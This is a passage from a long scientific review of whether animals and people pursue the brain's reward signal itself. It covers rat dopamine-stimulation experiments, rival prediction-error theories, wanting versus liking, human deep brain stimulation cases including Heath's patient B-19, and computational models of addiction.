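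The 50 Hz result weakens the worry that self-stimulating rats press merely out of habit. Habit wouldn't explain why a sound the rats had never heard near the levers sent them to the right one. The rats expected a particular outcome and could tell it apart from pellets. Their willingness to press ten times for it is a rough measure of how much they wanted it, which the transfer test doesn't measure.

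Millard and colleagues also tested whether the 20 Hz stimulation was too weak to have any effect. They checked whether it could overcome blocking, in which an animal ignores a new cue because an older one already predicts the reward. They first taught nine other rats that two lights came before two different foods. Then they added a new sound to each light and stimulated the dopamine neurons at 20 Hz whenever one of the two foods arrived. The rats later spent more time at the food port when they heard the sound that had come before that food.

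The researchers then used lithium chloride to put some of the rats off that food, and those rats responded less to the sound. The rats seem to have learned that the sound meant that particular food, since making the food sickening should have made little difference if the stimulation had only made the sound attractive in a general way. The stimulation was therefore strong enough to produce learning, even though other rats would hardly work for it.

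The same nine rats also pressed for stimulation at 50 Hz, and those that had learned more from the slower stimulation tended to press more for the faster, with a correlation of about 0.6. This suggests that both rates act on the same neurons. Recordings from seven neurons showed that the two trains produced about the same total number of impulses, because the neurons couldn't keep up with 50 pulses a second, but more of the impulses came early in the faster train. In three other rats, the faster train also released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain region that receives much of these neurons' output.

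### No reward, or a small one?

The groups were very small, and a failure to find transfer in six rats can't rule out a modest effect, although Millard and colleagues found the same thing when they trained a new set of rats with either food or 20 Hz stimulation. The blocking experiment also relied on one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. Its main result had a p-value of 0.047, and the more usual two-tailed test would have given about 0.09. The same is true of the correlation. The blocking result would be weak evidence by itself, but Steinberg and colleagues had already shown that dopamine stimulation can make rats learn about a cue they would otherwise ignore.

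Millard and colleagues conclude that a natural prediction error teaches without being a reward, and that stimulation at 50 Hz creates an artificial event that the animal treats as a reward. They write that "our learning experience does not contain representations of phasic dopamine," meaning that we never experience these short bursts of dopamine as rewarding in themselves.

Another reading is that the 20 Hz train was a small reward, worth taking when it was easy to get but not worth much work. The rats took the stimulation when it required one press, and they nose-poked a great many times when every poke delivered it. The dopamine recordings also fit this reading, because a food pellet released more dopamine than the 20 Hz train did. A train that matches the natural firing rate may therefore still produce a weaker signal than the natural one where dopamine is released. A weak reward would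 probably also produce weak transfer, which six rats might not be enough to detect.

To decide, researchers could find an amount of food so small that rats also refuse to press a lever five times for it. If a sound that came before this food still sent the rats to its lever, and the sound paired with 20 Hz stimulation still had no effect, the difference between the food and the stimulation would seem to be one of kind rather than degree.

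On either interpretation, rats value a burst at about the natural rate much less than the pellet that would normally trigger it. If rats worked for pellets only to get such bursts, they should have worked about as hard for the bursts alone. The argument would be stronger if the stimulation had also matched the pellet's effect on dopamine release.

### Reinforcement that animals don't seek

A different set of dopamine neurons provides a clearer case of teaching without wanting. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues trained mice to go to a left or right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. They measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the back of a large brain structure that helps select actions. Dopamine there rose when the mice turned away from the side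 being measured, and it hardly responded to reward.

The rise wasn't simply a sign of movement, because it shrank as the mice learned which way to go after each sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same turn produced a larger response again. Greenstreet and colleagues interpret the signal as an *action prediction error*:

action prediction error = action taken − how strongly the situation predicted that action

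Suppose a mouse has turned left half the time after hearing a certain sound. If it turns left again, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once it turns left nearly every time, the error is close to 0. The error is the same whether or not the turn earned any water.

When the researchers stimulated dopamine release there as the mice chose, the mice gradually became more likely to repeat that choice after the same kind of sound. The stimulation didn't directly trigger the movement, since the bias built up over the session and didn't appear on the stimulated trials themselves. But the mice showed no sign of wanting the stimulation. In a box where being in one place turned it on, they neither sought out nor avoided that place. When they could choose freely between ports, they didn't favour one that delivered it, though they did favour one that delivered dopamine stimulation to the ventral striatum, the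 region that includes the nucleus accumbens.

A system that only repeats what it has done before can't discover which actions are rewarded. In the study's simulations, a learner with only action prediction errors never mastered the task. A learner with reward prediction errors did, and one with both learned fastest. Reward first leads the learner to the right action, and repetition then makes that action a habit. This would explain why habits persist after the reward is devalued, because the outcome plays no part in storing them.

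The action prediction error is a borderline reward signal by the definition in this reference, because it strengthens behaviour but doesn't track reward. The experiment still shows that dopamine can reinforce an action in an animal that has no detectable interest in the dopamine.

### Rival accounts of the error

On the usual account, the reward prediction error carries an amount of value, which the brain adds to whatever came before. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) cites animals' repetition of actions followed by dopamine stimulation as a sign that the stimulation makes those actions valuable. That inference is questionable because the mice in the tone experiment also repeated actions but did not seem to value what followed.

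Melissa Sharpe, whose laboratory ran the 20 and 50 Hz experiment, thinks the burst is a more general signal to learn. In her view, it prompts the brain to connect two events, which can be a sound and a food or two sounds that mean nothing to the animal. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues, 2020) argues that such bursts help rats learn which events follow which without making the earlier cue valuable.

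Some of the best support for this view comes from an experiment that reverses the usual order, playing a sound just after food instead of before it. Rats trained this way learn that the sound goes with that food, but also that more food is less likely to follow. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) silenced dopamine neurons as the food gave way to the sound. The rats then showed neither kind of learning. If the neurons had been adding value to the sound, silencing them should have made it less attractive in general. In control tests, the sound hadn't become unpleasant to the rats, and they still noticed it.

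Recordings suggest the same thing. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine release while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another. The release tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues and, later, errors in predicting reward as well. So the signal still reflects value, but may not be limited to it.

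Some researchers still favour the older account. In *Dopamine and learning*, Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025) comment on a study which found that dopamine drives learning through a reward prediction error, not simply by making the reward seem better. They would disagree with Sharpe about whether the signal carries value. But in both accounts, the burst changes what the animal learns from the food without having to be part of what makes the food worth having.

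A third group of researchers thinks that dopamine helps animals find causes. The standard algorithm predicts how much reward will follow a cue. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the brain instead works backwards from events that matter, and that dopamine marks these events as ones whose causes are worth learning. When food arrives, for example, the brain searches for something that comes before food more often than expected by chance.

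In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, reported a result in favour of looking backwards. They played thirsty mice a short tone before each drop of sugar water. Nineteen mice waited a minute between trials and another 19 waited ten minutes. The mice with short waits, excluding two that never learned, needed an average of 94 trials before they began to lick at the tone. The mice with long waits needed fewer than nine. Both groups therefore took about the same total time to learn, even though one had ten times as many trials.

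Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after about 36 trials in one group and fewer than four in the other. The rule also held when the researchers compared waits of 30 and 300 seconds and when they used shocks instead of sugar.

In the worked example with the light and the food, each pairing closed half the remaining gap, however long the animal waited for the next one. An algorithm like that can't produce the mice's results with one fixed learning rate. It could if the rate grew with the time between rewards, but the standard theory gives no reason why it should. That growth is easier to explain if the brain learns by looking back from each reward, because rare rewards are more informative about their causes.

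The argument over forwards and backwards learning isn't settled. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weaken a learned response more when they come without warning than when they follow another cue, which they took as evidence for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) suggests instead that animals treat several cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable. Each extra reward that follows another cue would then help protect the learned response to the original cue.

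*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell and colleagues, 2025) adds new support for the standard algorithm. The researchers paired an odour with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres in the mouse nucleus accumbens, and neurons there gradually came to respond to the odour, much as they do when it predicts water. Stimulating the cell bodies of those neurons made the dopamine neurons fire a burst and then fall quiet. This pattern amounts to subtracting the signal a moment ago from the signal now, which is roughly what the algorithm needs to compute γV(next) − V(now). The same pattern appeared in untrained mice, so the circuit seems to be in place before learning starts.

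In Mesa (2026), *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, a news report on this work, the neuroscientist Kauê Costa notes that the team measured the mice's facial expressions, not their choices. Vijay Namboodiri, whose laboratory developed the backward-looking theory, says the findings don't completely rule the theory out. Naoshige Uchida, who led the work, doesn't claim that all reward learning depends on this algorithm, or even on dopamine.

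The question may not have a single answer. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, point out that dopamine neurons differ in their genes, targets and firing patterns. The classic prediction error is easiest to see in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens. Even there, dopamine can rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, when the error should be zero.

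Priestley and Akam (2026), in *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, suggest that this climb comes from mixing two kinds of value estimate. In the formula for δ, the value of the next situation would draw on the animal's planning, while the value of the present one would come only from its slower, model-free habit system. If planning gives the higher estimates, the error stays positive all the way to the food. This error would train the habit system's estimates toward those from planning.

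Dopamine may affect what an animal does at the time as well as what it learns. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers stimulated mice's dopamine neurons while a cue was on. The mice licked eagerly if the cue had previously been followed by reward, and very little if it hadn't. The stimulation produced little licking by itself, but it may help turn an existing expectation into action. So besides being something the animal wants or something that teaches it, a signal can make the animal want other things more.

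### Electrical stimulation may take another route

Rats' eagerness for electrical brain stimulation would be strong evidence about dopamine if the current worked by driving dopamine neurons. For decades most researchers thought it did, although indirectly. Dopamine fibres are thin and hard to excite with an electrode, so the current was more likely to act on thicker, faster fibres nearby. In the standard model, these fibres passed the signal on to the dopamine neurons, which carried the whole rewarding effect.

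Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and colleagues (2020) tested the model in *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* by giving rats a drug that keeps released dopamine active for longer. The rats worked for light that directly activated their dopamine neurons, and the researchers mapped their effort with the reward-mountain method. With the drug, weaker light produced the same amount of reward, and the rats were also willing to do more work for the light. In an earlier experiment that used electric current instead, the same drug had made rats willing to do more work but hadn't reduced the current needed to produce a given amount of reward.

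If the current had to pass through the dopamine neurons, boosting dopamine should have had the same two effects in both cases. The researchers couldn't reproduce the difference with the standard model, even in detailed simulations. They propose that the fast fibres and the dopamine neurons are parallel routes that join later, at the stage where the brain weighs rewards and pursues them.

Dopamine still matters for electrical self-stimulation, since drugs that reduce it make rats less willing to work for the current. But a rat that presses a lever thousands of times an hour may be responding to a signal that dopamine neurons don't carry. The rat experiments of the 1950s are therefore weaker evidence that animals want dopamine, though they remain equally good evidence that animals will work for some kind of artificial signal.

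### The salt lever

All the learning rules described so far store a record of past outcomes. But Robinson and Berridge showed in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013) that an animal can suddenly want something it has had only bad experiences with.

Researchers placed 12 rats in a chamber where metal levers slid out of the walls. The levers were only signals, and the rats didn't have to press them. When one lever appeared, a tube squirted sugar solution into the rat's mouth. When another appeared, it squirted salt solution about three times as salty as seawater, which made the rats gape in disgust. A third lever predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

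One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate a severe lack of sodium. The rats had never experienced this state, because laboratory food contains plenty of salt. The next day the levers came out again, but no liquid followed. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the salt lever's place on the wall before the lever came out.

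The drugs hadn't made the rats keen on levers in general. They showed no more interest than before in the sugar lever, and still ignored the one that predicted nothing. When they tasted the salt later that day, they now seemed to like it, but this didn't make the salt lever any more attractive. The attraction faded once their sodium was back to normal.

The rats approached the lever before receiving any salt in their new state, whereas a model-free learner, which relies on past reward, would have stayed away. Suppose the disgusting taste counts as −1, so that after training the salt lever has a value of −1. In the rat's new state the taste would count as +1. But a model-free learner changes its estimates only after something surprising happens, so the lever's value would still be −1 when it first slid out. If salt then arrived, the error would be 1 − (−1) = 2, and with a learning rate of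 0.5 the value would rise to 0. It would become positive only after a second squirt.

Ordinary planning doesn't explain the result either, if the planner relies on values learned from experience. A rat could predict perfectly well that the lever meant salt, but everything it remembered about salt was unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge think that the lever brought back the taste itself, and that the rat's brain evaluated the taste afresh according to its present need. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a formula for this kind of change. In the form that Robinson and Berridge use, it is roughly:

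attraction now = (learned reward + log κ) + γ × value of what comes next

The factor κ (kappa) stands for the animal's present state. If that state is the same as during training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the animal's response depends only on what it has learned. If a lack of sodium raises log κ to 2, a learned reward of −1 becomes an attraction of +1. The formula describes the reversal but doesn't fully explain it, because a single number for the animal's state can't determine which lever becomes attractive, and the rat must also remember which lever predicted salt.

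This sudden attraction seems to have limits. In earlier experiments, rats that had learned to perform an action for salt often didn't perform it when they first lacked sodium. They had to taste salt while deprived before they would work for it. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the results differ because a need can make a distinctive cue attractive in itself, whereas a deliberate choice between actions depends more on remembering how good the outcome was. Their rats approached a lever they associated with salt, which isn't quite the same as carrying out a plan to get some.

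Even so, the result counts against one simple account in which animals are drawn to whatever has produced a strong reward signal before, because salt had never done that for these rats. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that when rats taste salt, their dopamine neurons fire below the resting rate if the rats have enough sodium, and in bursts even larger than those for sugar if they lack it. The rats in the lever experiment had never experienced those bursts in response to salt when they ran to the lever, so they can't have learned to seek them.

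Salt may be a special case. The 2019 study describes it as the only food known to switch between punishing and rewarding an animal according to the body's needs, and an innate appetite for it would have helped animals survive. Few other things that a rat has learned to avoid are likely to become attractive so suddenly.

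## Did people given electrodes or dopamine drugs want more, and did they enjoy it?

Some people with electrodes in their brains have wanted more stimulation very badly. One man pressed his button up to 1,500 times in a session, and a woman used her device all day until she had an open sore on her finger. Other patients asked their doctors for a higher setting. Their enjoyment of the stimulation varied from case to case. Several described happiness in their own words, but in the two most famous cases the evidence of pleasure comes mainly from the doctors. Drugs that act like dopamine can also give people powerful urges with little sign of extra pleasure.

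### Heath's patients

In 1950, the psychiatrist Robert Heath began implanting electrodes in patients' brains at Tulane University in New Orleans. Most patients came from the back wards of the state mental hospitals. Heath was particularly interested in the septal region, where the electrode in Olds's first rat may have ended up.

*Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, an early paper on two of Heath's patients, reports that people will stimulate themselves at a high rate "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response". So even on Heath's own evidence, we can't infer enjoyment from how often someone pressed the button.

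Heath's best-known patient was a man he called B-19. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* retells the case from a paper Heath published in 1972. B-19 was 24, with epilepsy, depression and a history of drug abuse, and police were holding him for possession of marijuana when he agreed to take part. He was also gay, which American psychiatry then classed as a disorder, and Heath set out to change his orientation. Heath showed him a pornographic film of heterosexual sex, and later paid a woman $50 to have sex with him while wires ran from his head to equipment in the next room. Because B-19 was in custody, it was hard for him to refuse, or to tell Heath that the stimulation was nothing special.

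For limited periods, B-19 had a device that let him stimulate different parts of his own brain, and he soon concentrated on the septal region. He stimulated it 1,200 times in one three-hour session, about once every nine seconds, and 1,500 and 900 times on two other occasions. He protested whenever Heath took the device away. Heath wrote that B-19 reported pleasure, alertness, goodwill and sexual arousal. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) also lists euphoria, relaxation and confidence.

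Elliot Valenstein, who also studied self-stimulation in rats, accused Heath of working without controls and reading what he wanted into the data. Heath claimed, for example, that B-19 remained heterosexual and had a ten-month affair with a married woman, but a later review of his work casts doubt on this. Heath's plan depended on the stimulation being pleasurable, so his summary of B-19's feelings deserves some of the same doubt.

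### The woman with the pain implant

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Surgeons had implanted it to relieve chronic pain, and she could adjust the current herself with a dial.

She soon noticed that the stimulation also gave her erotic sensations. These were strongest when she ran the device continuously at 75 per cent of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength, according to the report as quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). She kept using the device despite several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. At worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and personal hygiene. The finger she used on the dial developed a chronic ulcer, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current.

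At times she begged for limits on her access to the stimulator, but after a short break she always demanded it back. Over two years she developed frequent anxiety attacks, felt detached from herself, periodically drank far too much water, and became almost completely inactive.

The rat experiments have no equivalent of her pleas. She wanted the next burst of current, but she also wanted someone to stop her from having it. Her requests for help suggest that, on reflection, she didn't value the stimulation above almost everything else, though we would conclude that she did if we looked only at what she gave up for it.

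### Asking for a higher setting

Doctors now use electrodes much more widely, in a treatment called deep brain stimulation. By 2011 more than 35,000 people had them for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders (Schermer, 2011, *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*), and a smaller number had them for psychiatric conditions. Usually a programmed device sends the pulses and patients have no button to press, so the evidence that they want more stimulation comes from what they ask their doctors for.

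Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. He had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a main target of dopamine neurons. When the battery powering them needed replacing, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried a range of voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety at each.

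| Setting | Happiness (out of 10) | Anxiety (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | Close to normal | Close to normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the man smiled broadly and said it was like being high on drugs. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which would also save the battery. The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher voltage because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused and told him it might not be healthy to live in permanent rapture. The man gave in, but eventually stopped coming for check-ups. Synofzik and two colleagues published the case in 2012.

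This man had felt happiness at the top of the scale the day before, and he asked for only a little more of it. He also found 5 volts too much, because the ecstasy felt almost out of control and his anxiety returned. Someone with a strong wireheading drive, who cared only about more reward, shouldn't mind the anxiety. But we don't know that 5 volts gave him a larger reward signal than 4, since a stronger current also reaches other cells.

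Schermer discusses a similar request from a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder. She suddenly felt very happy at one group of device settings, although her symptoms were no better. She asked her psychiatrist, Damiaan Denys, to leave the device as it was "because I finally feel well". Denys replied that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched it off.

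Such requests may be fairly common among people who have experienced a high. Of the 18 patients interviewed for *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, seven had about two days of unusually high mood and energy after a change of settings, usually an increase in voltage. Most enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer, though two found it a bit too much.

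Schermer worries about how far to trust requests patients make while the stimulation is on. The current might increase the desire for more current, much as a few free pulses led thirsty rats to choose stimulation over water. Denys's patient was feeling the effect when she asked to keep it, but Synofzik's patient was back at a setting that left him close to normal when he made his request, so it is better evidence of what he wanted when he wasn't high.

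### Wanting and liking

A person can be strongly drawn to something without enjoying it much. The reverse is also possible. In *Are wireheads happy?*, the blogger Yvain gives the example of loving every second of writing a novel but never getting past chapter two for lack of motivation to sit down and write.

Kent Berridge, who worked on the experiment with the salt lever, and his University of Michigan colleague Terry Robinson think that separate brain systems produce the pull towards a reward, which they call "wanting", and the pleasure of having it, which they call "liking". Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish this pull, which often comes in bursts when a person meets a reminder of the reward, from a considered desire based on memories and expectations. The woman with the pain implant seems to have had the pull without the considered desire.

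In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), Berridge recalls that he didn't expect to find this division. In the 1980s he and most of his colleagues thought dopamine produced pleasure. They measured pleasure in rats by putting small amounts of liquid into the animals' mouths and watching their faces. Rats react much like human babies, who lick their lips and move their tongues rhythmically when they taste something sweet, and gape and shake their heads at something bitter.

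Experiments on rats suggest that dopamine doesn't produce the pleasure of sugar. When researchers removed nearly all the dopamine from some rats' brains, the rats no longer wanted to eat at all. But when sugar reached their tongues, they still licked their lips in pleasure exactly as before. When the researchers raised dopamine with an electrode, rats ate eagerly but showed no more liking for the taste.

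Similar results in people began to appear around 2000. When a drug or special diet reduced volunteers' dopamine, they gave the usual ratings for how much they liked food, cocaine or heroin, but lower ratings for how much they wanted more. Raising dopamine with the medicine L-DOPA didn't increase ordinary people's ratings of pleasure.

Opioids, the family of chemicals that includes morphine and several of the brain's own messengers, can increase liking when they act on certain parts of the brain. Berridge's laboratory found several of these "hedonic hotspots" in rats, each about a cubic millimetre in volume. One is in the nucleus accumbens and another is in the ventral pallidum, which receives most of the accumbens's output. An opioid injected into a hotspot can double or triple a rat's liking reactions to sugar. Just outside the hotspot, the same injection makes the rat want to eat more without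 liking the taste more, and sometimes it likes the taste less. Dopamine doesn't increase liking even inside a hotspot.

The hotspots also have to act together to increase liking. If researchers stimulate one and suppress another, the extra liking disappears, though the extra wanting may remain. Berridge suggests that this fragility helps explain why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

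The evidence for hotspots in people is much thinner. Berridge and Kringelbach (2011) describe a man who lost oxygen to his brain during a drug overdose, which damaged the region of the ventral pallidum on both sides. Afterwards he was depressed and no longer enjoyed alcohol or craved drugs. His case fits the idea that this region matters for pleasure, but his wanting and liking declined together, so the case doesn't show that the two are separate.

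The rat experiments are good evidence that dopamine can make food more attractive without making it taste better. They are less informative about whether an electrode feels good, because a rat's face shows how it reacts to what is on its tongue, and a current could feel pleasant without making sugar taste better. The faces may not reveal feelings at all, since Berridge thinks liking reactions can occur unconsciously.

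### Gambling and extra pills

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, and the standard treatments make up for the lost dopamine. The brain turns one of these treatments, L-DOPA, into dopamine. Newer drugs called dopamine agonists act directly on dopamine receptors, whether or not the patient's neurons are releasing dopamine.

According to Berridge, 15 per cent or more of the patients who take these newer drugs develop compulsions, especially at high doses. They may gamble, shop, seek sex or spend hours on end on the internet or a hobby. Some take far more of their medication than prescribed. Patients with one of these compulsions often have two or three. Berridge's figure covers all of them together, so we can't tell from it how many patients overuse the medication itself.

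This is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the electrode stories. These patients had been among the people least likely to become addicts, and the compulsions typically decline when doctors reduce or stop the drug. When they take L-DOPA, patients with compulsions seem to release more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens than other patients do. Berridge reports that they don't seem to get more pleasure from the gambling or shopping, and that the urges often disturb them.

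Many of these patients pursue something other than the drug. A patient who wanted dopamine stimulation for its own sake could take another pill, which would be easier than going to a casino. The drug seems to have made gambling more attractive to him without making the drug's effect his goal. But a pill acts for hours, while an unexpected win probably brings the short burst of dopamine that signals a prediction error, so he may get something from gambling that he can't get from the pill.

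Patients who take too much of their dopamine medication come closer to pursuing the reward signal. But the medication also relieves stiffness and slowness, so patients who dread the return of these symptoms have another reason to take more.

### Which patients enjoyed the stimulation?

Berridge and his colleague Morten Kringelbach reexamined the electrode cases using the distinction between wanting and liking. They doubt that the electrodes gave these patients much pleasure. They point out that Heath never quotes B-19 as saying that the stimulation felt nice. It made him want to press the button again and have sex, but it never brought him to orgasm. During a session in the clinic, the woman with the pain implant described erotic sensations with some underlying anxiety, and she was extremely thirsty.

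On their account, the current made the button attractive, along with whatever else the patient saw or thought about at the time. A patient could then feel driven to press the button without enjoying the result, or even clearly expecting to enjoy it.

This view seems right about the urge but too sceptical about the pleasure. Heath wrote that B-19 reported pleasure, and the lack of a direct quotation might only reflect how psychiatrists wrote up their cases. The woman's doctors called her erotic sensations a "pleasurable response". The absence of orgasm proves little, since many pleasant experiences don't end in one. Both patients probably felt some pleasure, though the woman also felt a good deal of distress. But pleasure alone probably doesn't explain why she kept using the dial despite an ulcerated finger and a racing heart.

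Other patients showed wanting much more clearly than pleasure. When doctors first switched on a German man's electrode, he remarked that he was in Cologne, had never visited its cathedral and planned to go soon. He went the day after the operation. A woman with an electrode in the subthalamic nucleus, a common target in Parkinson's disease, needed only three or four hours' sleep, fell in love with two neurologists and bought clothes without restraint. She was also tense and hostile, and believed that her sons were plotting to get her money. In both cases the stimulation increased the patient's interest in things other than the stimulation itself, and neither report describes the patient asking for more current.

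Synofzik's patient is the clearest example of pleasure, and his doctors published his case a year after Berridge and Kringelbach's review. *What's in a "smile?"* (2004) describes another patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who smiled and felt euphoric during stimulation near the nucleus accumbens.

*Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* documents a more recent case on video. A man with Parkinson's disease became ecstatic as soon as his doctors switched on an extra electrode contact on the left side of his brain. His score on a mood questionnaire, where lower is better, fell from 51 at his usual settings to −4, then returned to 46 when the doctors restored those settings. He also became more impulsive during the stimulation, pacing about, grabbing an examiner by the leg and swinging his arms as if conducting an orchestra.

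*Theta Oscillations at Subthalamic Region Predicts Hypomania State After Deep Brain Stimulation* covers 22 people with Parkinson's disease whose mood rose while doctors were adjusting their electrodes. The researchers chose these patients because they had reacted this way, so the study can't be used to estimate how common the reaction is. It is still good evidence that stimulation-induced euphoria is real.

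Stimulation made one man with Parkinson's disease laugh, which he found amusing at first. Several doctors in the room began laughing too, so some of his good mood may have come from contagious laughter rather than directly from the stimulation. As the stimulation continued, he found the laughter unpleasant and asked the doctors to stop.

These patients were also seriously ill, which makes it hard to separate pleasure from relief. When Synofzik's patient scored 10 for happiness, his anxiety had vanished. He had lived with anxiety for years, so relief might account for much of his joy. A healthy person might feel something different at the same voltage.

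Moving the electrode a few millimetres might also change what a patient feels. Heath's electrodes in the septal region may have affected the nucleus accumbens, where a small hotspot for liking lies next to tissue that produces wanting without liking. Doctors are more likely to write up a patient who can't stop adjusting the stimulation than one who uses it as prescribed, so the published cases probably exaggerate how compelling stimulation usually is.

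### Did anyone want the signal itself?

None of these reports describes a patient who asked for a reward signal as such. Synofzik's patient wanted to be a little happier, and Denys's patient wanted to keep feeling well. Nothing either patient said suggests that they would have refused the same feeling produced by other means.

Other people given electrodes wanted relief from depression. The neurologist Helen Mayberg treats severe depression by stimulating area 25, a small part of the cortex that is active when people feel sad. In 2003 her first patient suddenly felt a great calm and compared it to seeing the first shoots of spring. The calm vanished when the current stopped. Mayberg says her patients know she has only removed something that was bothering them and hasn't given them anything.

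She expects that if doctors stimulate the reward system instead, patients will "demand more and more current". Thomas Schlaepfer, a psychiatrist who treats depression this way, disagrees. He stimulates the medial forebrain bundle, a tract where rats readily stimulate themselves, and says the worst effect of too much current has been a tingling sensation, as if the patient had drunk too much coffee. Steady, programmed stimulation may be less compelling than a brief burst that follows a button press, which would help explain why his patients don't behave like Olds's rats.

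B-19 and the woman with the pain implant come closest to wanting the signal. But B-19 didn't treat the button as a replacement for sex, as he might have done if the signal were all he wanted from sex. The woman's case is harder because she gave up so much. To find out whether she wanted the signal or the erotic feeling, her doctors would have needed a setting that reinforced turning the dial just as strongly but produced no feeling. If Berridge and Kringelbach are right, she might have kept turning it. But then her urge would have been to turn the dial rather than to get the signal, just as the rats' urge was to press the lever. Unlike the rats, she knew that she was controlling a current in her brain, but nothing in the report suggests that this was why she wanted to turn the dial.

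## Do people and animals addicted to drugs pursue the reward signal?

Addictive drugs act directly on the brain's reward system, so addiction is the usual example of a learner that pursues its own reward signal. A person who gives up a job and a family for heroin resembles a rat that gives up food to press the lever. But most rats choose sweetened water over cocaine when offered both, and most people who try an addictive drug never become addicted to it. Many of those who do would rather not want the drug, and some take medicines to make it less rewarding. They seem to pursue the drug and what it does for them rather than the reward signal itself.

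Cocaine raises dopamine by blocking the pumps that carry it back into the neurons that released it, so the dopamine acts for longer after each release. Nicotine activates receptors in the ventral tegmental area and makes the dopamine neurons there fire more strongly in bursts. Heroin and other opioids raise dopamine less directly, mainly by suppressing cells that normally inhibit the dopamine neurons. They also act on the opioid system, which Berridge links to liking, so a heroin user may get a burst of pleasure as well as an urge to take the next dose.

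### A surge that prediction can't cancel

With food, learning stops once the animal fully predicts the meal. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish suggested that drugs break this rule. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, added a surge of dopamine, D, to the standard error formula. The surge comes from the drug's chemistry, so it arrives however well the user predicts the dose:

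δ = the larger of: r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, and D

Suppose a cue comes before each dose of a drug. The dose has an ordinary reward of 1 and a surge of 0.2. The learning rate is 0.5 and γ is 1, as in the earlier example with the light and the food.

| Dose | Value of the cue | Error when the drug arrives | Value of a cue for food worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
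| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.2 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 0.2 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10.65 | 0.2 | 1 |

At the fourth dose, the ordinary sum would be 1 − 1.05 + 0.2 = 0.15, but the error can't fall below D, so it is 0.2. From then on, the drug cue's value rises by 0.1 with every dose, while the food cue's value settles at 1.

The cue's value grows without limit only because the error can't fall below a minimum. If the surge were just added to the formula, the value would level off at 1.2 and the error would fall to zero, as if the drug were a slightly better food. As with electrical stimulation, it isn't obvious which of the two happens in the brain, but Redish assumed that drugs keep the error positive.

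Redish's simulations used a surge of only 0.025 alongside a reward of 1. A simulated user therefore takes the drug at first because it is rewarding in the ordinary way. The overvaluation builds up over hundreds of choices, and price increases matter less and less to the user as it grows. But at any stage, the user can still choose a large enough alternative reward over the drug. Redish thought this might explain why paying people to stay off drugs works only some of the time.

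He called it "highly unlikely" that values really grow forever. In another version of the model, dopamine becomes 1 per cent less effective with each dose, so the values stay finite. The simulated user still behaves in much the same way.

The simulated user has no concept of dopamine and isn't trying to get any. The dopamine surge strengthens whatever led to the dose, so the user comes to overvalue the dealer, the needle and the drug. The surge can't strengthen anything until it happens, so the model doesn't explain why merely reading about cocaine would produce a craving. If Redish is right, addiction involves learning from a faulty reward signal to overvalue things, rather than wanting the signal itself.

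### Can an old cue block a new one?

In Redish's model, a drug always produces a prediction error, so an animal should keep learning about new cues for the drug even when an old cue already predicts it. This predicted absence of blocking is easy to test.

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found ordinary blocking. Rats that had already learned one cue for cocaine learned little about a second cue presented with it.

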